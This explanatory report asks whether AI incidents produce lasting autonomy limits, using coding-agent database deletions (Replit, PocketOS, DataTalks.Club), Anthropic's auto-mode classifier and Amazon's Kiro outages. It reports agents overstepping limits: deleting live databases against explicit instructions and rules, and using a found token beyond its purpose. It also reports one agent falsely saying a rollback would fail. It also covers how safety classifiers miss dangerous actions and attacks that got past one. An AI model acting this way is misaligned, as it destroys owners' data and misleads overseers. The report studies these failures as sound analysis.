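# Do harmful incidents lead to lasting limits on AI autonomy?

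## What counts as a lasting correction

An AI system has autonomy to the extent that it may act without a person approving or watching each step. A spam filter that deletes messages on its own has a little autonomy, while a driverless taxi has a great deal. So does a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes software, runs commands and changes files until it finishes a task. Companies grant autonomy because supervision is slow and costs money. Sometimes they over-delegate, granting more autonomy than the system's reliability in that task warrants, and people sometimes get hurt or lose property as a result. Regulators may then suspend a permit, a manufacturer may recall its cars, or a manager may require human sign-off. Some of these measures last, but others fade once news coverage ends.

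In an invented example, a shop lets an AI agent pay refunds with nobody checking, although the agent accepts about one forged claim in five. Over one weekend it pays £40,000 to fraudsters. The manager could then require a clerk to approve every refund above £100. This is an approval gate, a point where the AI must stop until a person agrees to the action. Approval gates are one form of autonomy limit, a correction that reduces what the AI may do on its own; bans and speed caps are others. Alternatively, the manager could keep only £2,000 in the account the agent draws on. The agent would go on paying refunds as before, but a bad weekend would cost at most £2,000. This is a containment fix, a correction that limits the damage an error can do and leaves the AI as free to act as it was. Backups and isolated test systems are containment fixes in software.

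Corrective tightening means any restriction on an AI system's autonomy that somebody adopts because of a harmful incident. Requiring a clerk to approve the system's payments counts, but keeping less money in the account it pays from does not, even though the smaller account may well save more money. The distinction matters because the dispute is over whether harm leads people to give AI less freedom to act. If both kinds of correction counted, every new backup would have to be recorded as a limit on AI.

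### Harm as a late brake

The reactive brake view holds that caution does work, but only after harm has occurred. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the factories first. Where errors have serious consequences, they see "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already, often backed by a regulator. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most still ran on statistical methods decades old. A sepsis predictor that the software company Epic sold to hospitals shows why. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases on the wards. One of its inputs in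 training had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be constantly tempted to remove human bottlenecks and let AI complete larger tasks on its own. They also expect the resulting risks to "act as a natural check against ceding too much control", since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Where firms can push the cost of accidents onto others, as American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once did, they predict a race to the bottom until regulation makes the firms bear that cost. They mention liability only as one regulatory tool, alongside inspections and labelling. They point to nuclear power, where accidents hurt people nearby and provoked a backlash that severely held back the industry in many countries, and to self-driving cars, where companies with worse safety records fell behind a more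 careful rival, a difference they attribute to safety.

The finance example in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports their argument less than it first appears to. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, American markets added new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Trading programs still buy and sell as freely as before on ordinary days, so by the definitions above, a circuit breaker is closer to a containment fix than to an autonomy limit. Narayanan and Kapoor are also doubtful about requiring human approval at every step. They expect that people would approve actions without really checking them, or that the supervised product would lose to a less safe one. They prefer controls such as narrow access rights and reversible actions. A reader could therefore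 accept most of the essay and still expect incidents to produce containment fixes and few lasting limits on what AI may do alone.

Political scientists have studied how disasters lead to rules under the name of focusing events, a term that Thomas Birkland did most to establish. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes focusing events as rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm, hold public attention and weaken the obstacles that normally block action. In a related model by the political scientist John Kingdon, which the newsletter The Option Space applies to AI, policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and somebody is ready to push the proposal through. The Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 led to two binding treaties within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed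 and could draft them.

These openings close again as attention shifts, interests regroup or another crisis arrives. Chatham House concludes that reform survives only if enough people with influence still gain from keeping it. The scale of a harm is a poor guide to how long the response to it will last. The banking rules introduced after the 2008 crash had regulators, legislation and expert staff behind them from the start, and the international bodies that governments strengthened or created then remain central almost twenty years later. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts but led to few lasting international arrangements for handling the next such threat.

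Narayanan and Kapoor name social media as an exception, where researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms cause. A teenager's depression is harder to trace to a product fault than a crash is, and regulators have been slow to act. If much of the damage from AI turns out to be this hard to trace, there will be no clear fault to prompt a limit. Rapid adoption is a further difficulty. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no example of it in consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025) records in *2025*, his review of the year, that Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code in February and put its sales at an annual rate of $1 billion by early December. It is debatable whether software work counts as consequential, but an agent with access to a personal computer can delete the owner's files.

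### Why harm might change nothing

On the opposing no-force view, caution does not limit delegation at all, even after harm. Part of the support for this view comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because of a faulty seal. Engineers had known about the problem for years, but launches kept succeeding and NASA stopped taking the risk seriously. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

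The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied her idea to AI. He observes that vendors increasingly let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, they become less careful or drop human oversight. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison (2025) took up Rehberger's essay because it addressed his own worry that nobody would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing loss. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them.

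Most coding agents ask for confirmation before almost every action, but users can turn this off, a setting programmers call YOLO mode. In his review of the year, Willison admits that he works this way all the time, though he knows the risks well. "It hasn't burned me yet", he writes, and adds that this is the problem. Lenny's Newsletter's notes on a later interview with him still list an AI *Challenger* disaster as the likely result of unsolved prompt injection.

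This explains how people drift into over-delegation while nothing bad happens, but the no-force view needs a separate argument for why they would carry on after something bad had happened. Campaigners on AI risk have one, from their debate over "warning shots". Some expect a disaster short of catastrophe to make the danger concrete and persuade governments to act. Sceptics answer that people don't automatically understand what a disaster shows. Suppose an AI dispatcher sends ambulances to the wrong addresses for a month. One town blames staff shortages, another blames a faulty map update, and the contractor's lawyers offer a third explanation. By the time investigators find the common cause, most of the public has stopped following the story, and the next such failure will seem familiar. On this account, an event moves people only if they already understand the danger, quickly recognise the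 event as an example of it, and know what to do next. Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to restraint, since a company that suffers an AI-assisted break-in may respond by buying more AI to defend itself. Some campaigners reject the premise that governments need a disaster before they act, since governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one.

The sceptics show that an unprepared public wastes the chance for change that a disaster brings, and several of them say the remedy is preparation. They do not show that harm has no effect. The shuttle's history is also a problem for that stronger claim, because NASA grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years after the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. But the correction did not last. After flights resumed, insulating foam struck shuttles at launch, and managers again grew used to a known problem because the shuttles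 came home safely. In 2003 a foam strike destroyed *Columbia*.

A third possibility, which neither side has taken up, is that a correction may make further autonomy easier to grant. Willison notes that coding agents running on the vendor's servers can skip confirmation questions by default because they can't damage anyone's personal computer. In that case, the isolation came first and removed the reason for requiring approval. If an incident leads a company to build similar isolation, the AI may end up with more freedom than it had before, and the company may be right to grant it.

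### Five questions for each case

Almost any incident leads to a statement, which is consistent with all of these positions. The following questions are narrow enough to distinguish between them.

1. Did the correction limit the AI or only its surroundings? Companies often announce several measures at once, so each needs its own answer.

2. Who imposed it, and can they undo it alone? A manager can add an approval gate in an afternoon, with no treaty or statute, and can remove it just as quickly without telling anybody. A company cannot lift a regulator's suspension by itself.

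3. Was it still in force after twelve months? The period is arbitrary, though it is long enough for public attention to move elsewhere. Relaxation, the later loosening or removal of a limit, can also happen by degrees. If the shop raises its £100 threshold to £500 and then to £5,000, the rule is still on the books and the clerk has almost nothing to approve. The shuttle's grounding would pass a twelve-month test, which is a reminder that passing it does not make a limit permanent. For anything adopted in the summer of 2026 the answer must wait until the summer of 2027.

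4. Did it spread? Spread is the adoption of a correction by parties that did not suffer the incident. Without it, customers may simply move to a less careful competitor. It can take a long time. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a joint institute that inspected every member's plants, and according to The Option Space it took Chernobyl, seven years later, for operators worldwide to copy the model.

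5. Did harm fall relative to exposure? Exposure is the amount of AI use against which one counts incidents, such as miles driven, refunds paid or court filings drafted.

### Counting incidents against use

The last question takes some arithmetic, which a second invented shop can illustrate. Its refund agent is far more reliable than the first shop's. In the year before the shop made a correction, the agent handled 100,000 refunds and made 10 harmful errors. In the year after, it handled 300,000 refunds and made 20. A newspaper could truthfully report that errors doubled, but use tripled, so the error rate fell by a third, from 1 per 10,000 refunds to about 0.67. At the old rate, the agent would have made 30 errors in the second year.

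Whoever pays for the errors now faces twice as many. The error rate is the better measure of whether the agent became safer to use, but it is uncertain with numbers this small. If errors occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from about 0.3 to 1.4, so the shop could not rule out that the rate had stayed the same or risen somewhat. The rate could also have fallen because the shop gave the agent easier refunds in the second year, or because staff stopped reporting small mistakes.

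Severity can change the result again. Say the average error cost £1,000 in the first year, and a containment fix cut that to £300 in the second. Total losses would fall from £10,000 to £6,000 even though errors doubled, and losses per 10,000 refunds would fall from £1,000 to £200. The shop would have reduced harm relative to exposure without placing any limit on the AI.

### Why timing does not show cause

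Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals responsible. The Option Space traces the treaty's history back to 1974, when researchers proposed that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer. Industry lobbying held off regulation for the next ten years. By 1985 the United Nations Environment Programme had the institutional framework in place, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and had reason to support a ban. The discovery of the hole probably broke the deadlock, but it had much less influence on what the treaty contained. The same discovery in 1975 might have led to no action.

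Comparing two accidents of similar severity helps more than comparing a single pair of dates. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident both have the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events. Chernobyl led to binding treaties and Fukushima to a non-binding action plan, so something besides severity must explain the difference.

AI incidents are frequent and AI companies revise their rules often, so nearly every new rule will closely follow some incident, whether or not that incident prompted it. Organisations also tend to tighten their rules after an unusually bad month, and the next month is usually better whatever anyone does, so a useless correction can look effective. Researchers have tried to measure how often incidents draw a response, and psychologists have run experiments on how people's trust changes after a machine errs, but neither kind of research establishes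 why a particular organisation adopted a particular rule.

Showing that an incident led to a limit takes specific evidence. The people who wrote the rule may cite the incident, or the rule may closely fit the failure, as a speed cap would after a high-speed crash. A draft that predates the incident is evidence against this. It also helps to know whether similar firms that had no incident left their own rules alone, but this comparison can mislead. If one crash frightens a whole industry, the firms that never crashed will tighten their rules too, and the comparison will show no effect even though the crash had one.

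## Replit and PocketOS: coding agents that deleted live databases

Coding agents make a good first test because the companies that sell them can change the product within days, without a regulator's permission. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a website where people describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live company database. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody may change a live system, and despite his instructions to make no further changes without explicit permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that, by the agent's own count, the deletion affected records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune reported that he recovered the data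 by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was improving its rollback system. He also wrote that it was "actively working on" a planning mode that would let users discuss a project with the agent without risking the code. Lemkin welcomed the changes. Asked what he would do differently, he told Fortune that he would not have believed the agent's report that the data was gone, but he did not say he would have given it less freedom.

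The separation and the better rollback are containment fixes. Separation is harder to classify because it puts live data out of the agent's reach, but the agent still writes and runs code in the development copy without anyone approving each step. The planning mode would be a strict autonomy limit for as long as a user keeps it on. It would also improve on the freeze, which the software evidently did not enforce, since the agent's commands ran.

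### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's database while running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a login credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also be used to delete live data. One request deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the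 same volume. The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records a 30-hour outage. By Crane's account, though, PocketOS was already running again on the old backup, with large gaps, when Railway still could not tell him, more than 30 hours after the deletion, whether it could recover the data.

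Reports also disagree about the day, but the agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* shows that Crane's post is dated that Saturday. In it he places the deletion on the previous afternoon and calls 23 April "the day before our incident".

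As at Replit, written instructions had failed. Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and he published the list as a confession. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but this one does show that the model had been given the rules. Crane concluded that a system prompt, the standing instructions a vendor gives its model, is advisory and enforces nothing.

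### What the vendors changed

Railway recovered the data and changed its software within a week. Until then, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API, the channel that programs use, took effect at once. Mahmoud Abdelwahab announced on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the 48-hour delay now covered the API and that Railway had also delayed the deletion of backups.

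There is unusually good evidence that the incident prompted the delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), a changelog of 1 May, states that the company shipped it after seeing an agent delete a production database with a token found on a developer's machine. The delay also closely matches the failure. However, Railway already knew about the gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reported that a customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same API request. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to the website. Railway shipped the fix only after a widely read post about an AI agent. Its spokeswoman told Simon Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating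 Guardrails*, that the further improvements it was discussing with Crane were already in development before the deletion. The incident probably affected the timing of the fix more than its content.

Crane had asked for an approval gate, which would have been stricter. Destructive operations would have required a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. With Railway's delay, an agent holding a broad token can still send the same request, and the owner has two days to notice.

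He also wanted tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single project, but that the steps for creating one did not make the right choice obvious, and the easiest route gave more access than the job needed. Railway promised to revisit this, and Abdelwahab concedes that "none of this is finished". In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on the company's forum, customers asked for narrower keys, and the reply pointed to the two-day grace period.

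Railway also wants agents to connect through its own server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived access, instead of the raw API. The server would limit what an agent can do, but it predates the incident, since Crane complained that Railway had promoted it the day before. Abdelwahab presents it as part of a platform for people "letting the agent do most of the work". Railway responded to an agent's mistake by making its service safer for agents, and it expected them to use it more.

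Chandler's report and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* include a response from Railway but none from Cursor or Anthropic. According to Crane, a Cursor employee had admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict an agent to planning, after an agent deleted files against explicit instructions. Anthropic reworked permissions in its own coding agent, Claude Code, during 2026, but that work began a month before the PocketOS deletion, and those permissions do not apply to agents running in Cursor.

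### The DataTalks.Club deletion as a check

Vendors have a commercial reason to change the systems around an agent rather than limit the agent itself, but an owner who loses his own data might choose differently. On 26 February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online data engineering school DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what exists. He had left that record on his old laptop, so Terraform began to create everything a second time. While the agent removed the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old record to his new laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's record now listed the real course platform. The agent then proposed a single command to destroy everything in the record. Grigorev saw the command and let it run.

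Grigorev lost two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud support staff found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later. The agent had earlier recommended keeping the new project separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev's own account, states that "Agents no longer execute commands" in Terraform. Claude Code may still help prepare a plan, but Grigorev reviews it and runs every command himself. This contradicts Chandler, who writes that none of Grigorev's preventive measures involved changes to the agent. The account also describes containment fixes at length: backups outside Terraform's control, a nightly test that restores one of them, and protection against deletion. Of all the corrections in the three cases, the ban on running Terraform commands most plainly limits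 an agent.

Grigorev's ban on agent commands may not have lasted. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that he had been running the agent with its permission checks switched off, and that he did not want to go back to the old way of working because the tools save so much time. When asked about his guardrails, he listed the backups, the deletion protection and a separate Terraform project, and did not mention the ban. He said an agent should have no access to a production database at all, but that he accepted the trade-off in his own case. He may have forgotten to mention the ban, but if he dropped it, nobody else would have had any reason to notice.

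| Who made the change | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate development and live databases | Containment fix |
| Replit | Improved rollback | Containment fix |
| Replit | Planning mode, promised in July 2025 | Autonomy limit while the user selects it |
| Railway | 48-hour delay on deletions through the API, with backups covered | Containment fix |
| Railway | Clearer choice of token powers, under review | Containment fix, if adopted |
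| Grigorev | Independent backups, restore tests, deletion protection | Containment fix |
| Grigorev | Agent may not run Terraform commands | Autonomy limit, possibly lapsed |

### Longer runs at Replit

Replit adopted no limit in July that applied to every user, and it soon gave its agent more freedom. On 10 September 2025, seven weeks after Fortune reported the deletion, the company launched Agent 3. Masad called it ten times more autonomous and "the 'Full Self-Driving' moment of software" in a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Replit launches Agent 3 for autonomous workflows and testing*. Replit's *Agent 3 Launch* (2025) gives the longest unattended run as 200 minutes, and AiNews' *Replit launches Agent 3* gives 20 minutes for Agent 2 and two for Agent 1. The maximum therefore rose tenfold with each version, with no visible slowdown after the July deletion. These are vendor maximums,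 and an ordinary session may be far shorter.

A company teaser promised to remove "the need for manual oversight". One customer who quoted it in a forum thread, *Replit 3 latest teaser video*, refused to let an agent run for hours because he was worried about the bill. On 19 September Replit (2025) added a setting with four levels of autonomy. At Low the agent only carries out a task list, while Max allows "completely autonomous planning". The setting therefore lets users restrict the agent as well as give it more freedom. Perhaps the separation of databases made Replit more comfortable with three-hour runs, since an agent working on a development copy can do far less damage. The timing fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with a product plan unrelated to the deletion.

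### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's changes give firmer evidence that controls built from past errors can justify more autonomy. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change and command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a setting in which software makes those decisions, first as a preview for teams and from 10 July for all users. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), described the old default as "purposefully conservative" and advised using the new mode in isolated environments.

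Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit within the project without a check. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary, which could bias its decision. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged. After a block, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

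Anthropic illustrates the blocked behaviour with cases from its internal incident log. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. The errors Anthropic had recorded thus informed a control that took over a decision users used to make.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every action carefully, but a clear gain for somebody who had switched the checks off.

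Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, sixteen weeks after the PocketOS deletion. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that users now rarely checked requests carefully. They approved 97 per cent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them.

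The testers were working on somebody else's invented project, where a deleted database would not have hurt them, so owners of real data might do better. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. Low stakes do not explain that decline, though it may partly reflect the fact that people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

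Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the sessions. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

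Claude Code started with manual approval, which was not a response to an incident, so replacing it is not relaxation as this report defines it. Still, after three widely reported deletions, Anthropic, whose models had run two of the agents, moved its default towards less human approval and argued from evidence that this was safer. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice would have been hard to follow in either of the 2026 deletions, because Crane's agent was supposed to be working in a test copy and Grigorev believed he was removing duplicates.

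The direction has not changed since. According to an update dated 22 October 2026, auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

### How users loosen their own controls

Users had also been giving agents more autonomy without any change of default. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, these were the longest one in a thousand runs, measured between October 2025 and January 2026, and the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were gradually extending trust and that better models were not the only cause.

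In the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users, according to Blockchain News.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but somebody who approves every action has less need to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate does not show greater care. Watching also helps little when the damage takes nine seconds. The study, as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes part of the shift to users adjusting a cautious default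 to their own preferences. People who were disappointed early may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

These figures describe people for whom things mostly went well, and Vaughan's account of NASA predicts drift under that condition. They cannot show what users do after a loss, though a later figure is slightly more relevant. As of June 2026, two months after PocketOS, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and Anthropic estimated that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The publicity did not reverse that growth, but without the earlier figures it is impossible to tell whether it slowed it.

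### Who could hold the vendors to their changes

Masad announced Replit's changes in a social media post, and Railway described its own in a blog post and a changelog. Either company can undo its changes without anyone's permission. Railway may well keep its 48-hour delay, because the delay is easy to maintain and would be awkward to withdraw after such publicity, but no customer or regulator can require Railway to keep it. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but a damages award could compensate PocketOS without obliging Railway to keep the delay for other customers. The OECD and the AI Incident Database can record a deletion but cannot order a correction.

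Outsiders have examined Anthropic's claims more closely than those of the other vendors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied attacks that had got past auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent across attacks Anthropic had seen and a further set it had not. However, Apollo was working with Anthropic on a two-week pilot, and Anthropic's account does not indicate that Apollo has a say over the default.

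Pressure could also come from insurers, if they required separate live databases as a condition of cover, or from employers. Amazon, for example, reviewed its practices after outages that internal documents partly linked to AI-assisted code. Beatrice Nolan (2026) notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code users can decide which actions need their permission, and that some prefer fewer checks because it saves time. Employers already have some direct control, since an administrator can set the default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode, as long as Anthropic keeps offering the switch. Garner Health, an American company, used the same control to turn auto mode on for all 550 of its employees.

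## Amazon: senior sign-off after outages linked to AI-assisted code

An employer can require a senior person to approve its engineers' AI-assisted work before it goes ahead, which vendors of coding agents rarely require of customers. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that Amazon had set such a rule for its online shop. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. The company did tighten its controls after the outages, but it is uncertain how far the changes were aimed at AI and whether any remain in place.

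### The Kiro interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, its engineers let Kiro change a live system. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times for *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Customers in parts of mainland China could not use AWS Cost Explorer, which shows their spending, for 13 hours.

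Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error. It said an engineer had been using an account with broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it pushes changes, but that it was running with its operator's permissions. Amazon therefore already had an approval gate, which apparently did not stop the agent.

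Amazon described this as a problem of access control, not AI autonomy, but the two are hard to separate. Permissions determine what an agent can do without asking, so giving it a role that can delete a live environment also gives it the autonomy to do so, even if no one intended that. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage, but a senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

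Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. It presented the rule as a safeguard against a repeat, which is better evidence that the incident prompted the rule than timing alone. The rule limits AI autonomy if it covers agents, but The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified whether it applied when an agent sought access, or who counts as a peer. The rule probably changed some habits, since TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* found that Kiro's users inside AWS had not always reviewed its output.

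The number of incidents is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) records at least two incidents. It also describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised, although the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed them. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated.

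### The March outages and the briefing note

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). On Thursday 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment.

The following Tuesday Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, used a normally optional weekly meeting for a "deep dive" into the failures and asked staff to attend. The Financial Times saw the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely, and included "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The note listed new use of generative AI without fully established safeguards as one of the contributing factors. According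 to the newspaper, Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

In a post on 11 March, Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company said it had updated its internal guidance.

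The deleted reference to AI has attracted the most attention. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone removed the mention of AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion may have been an attempt to hide an embarrassing finding or a correction to a hasty draft.

The note and the denial conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. The original note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's count covered outages within about a week. One of those outages could have involved AI while AI-assisted changes also contributed to the longer run of failures, which Amazon's post did not address. "AI-assisted" is also a broader category than "AI-written", since it includes changes an engineer makes on a chatbot's advice. Some coverage overstated AI's role. For example, heise online's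 *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reported that AI-generated changes triggered the problems, although the note listed them as one factor among several.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro, and some of the employees who spoke anonymously object to the company's push for AI or to its job cuts. Amazon has kept its internal post-mortems private, so outsiders cannot check either account.

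In the one incident that Amazon acknowledges, the AI could only give advice, and a person carried it out. Limits on what an agent may do alone would therefore have made no difference, but a second reviewer who knew the system might have noticed that the wiki was out of date.

### Whether the sign-off rule existed

Amazon told Fortune's Sasha Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon then withdrew, or one that only some teams applied. Amazon's engineers had always reviewed each other's code, which makes it harder to tell what changed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the change as a separate approval requirement for AI output.

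Other leaked documents show that Amazon added some checks. According to Roytburg, CNBC reported that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. Business Insider obtained documents, summarised by NDTV, on a 90-day "code safety reset" of 335 Tier-1 systems, those that directly affect shoppers. Before deploying a change to these systems, engineers had to document it and get two reviews.

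NDTV describes the two-review requirement as applying to changes whether a person or an AI wrote them. That might reconcile the documents with Amazon's denial, since the company could add reviewers for all code on its critical systems and still truthfully say it had no special rule for engineers who used AI. On those 335 systems, the effect on AI would be much the same as under a special rule, because two people would have to approve an agent's change before it reached customers. On other systems, a junior engineer's AI-assisted change would face only the usual review.

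### What a senior signature costs

Under the rule as the Financial Times described it, an engineer could still use an agent to write or modify code, but a more senior colleague would have to approve the change before it went live. The rule restricts deployment but not the agent's work in a development copy. It also depends on somebody identifying the change as AI-assisted, and an engineer who accepts a few suggested lines or rewrites an agent's draft may not think the label applies.

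The main burden of the rule is the time it takes from senior engineers. Suppose ten junior and mid-level engineers each submit three AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. That is ten hours of reviewing a day, or two and a half hours each for four senior engineers. If lay-offs leave only two of them, each spends five hours a day on reviews. If better tools then raise output from three changes to five, each needs more than eight hours. The team could let changes queue, which would slow the use of AI. Or the two reviewers could spend five minutes on each change and finish in about two hours each, but the reviews would then catch much less, even though the rule was still in force.

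A review queue limits how much AI output reaches customers, but every hour of delay gives managers a reason to shorten the review or remove it. Reviewers may also become less careful. Testers hired by Anthropic stopped fewer of the planted dangerous commands as their sessions grew longer. Similarly, one Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". One anonymous account is not enough to establish how common this is.

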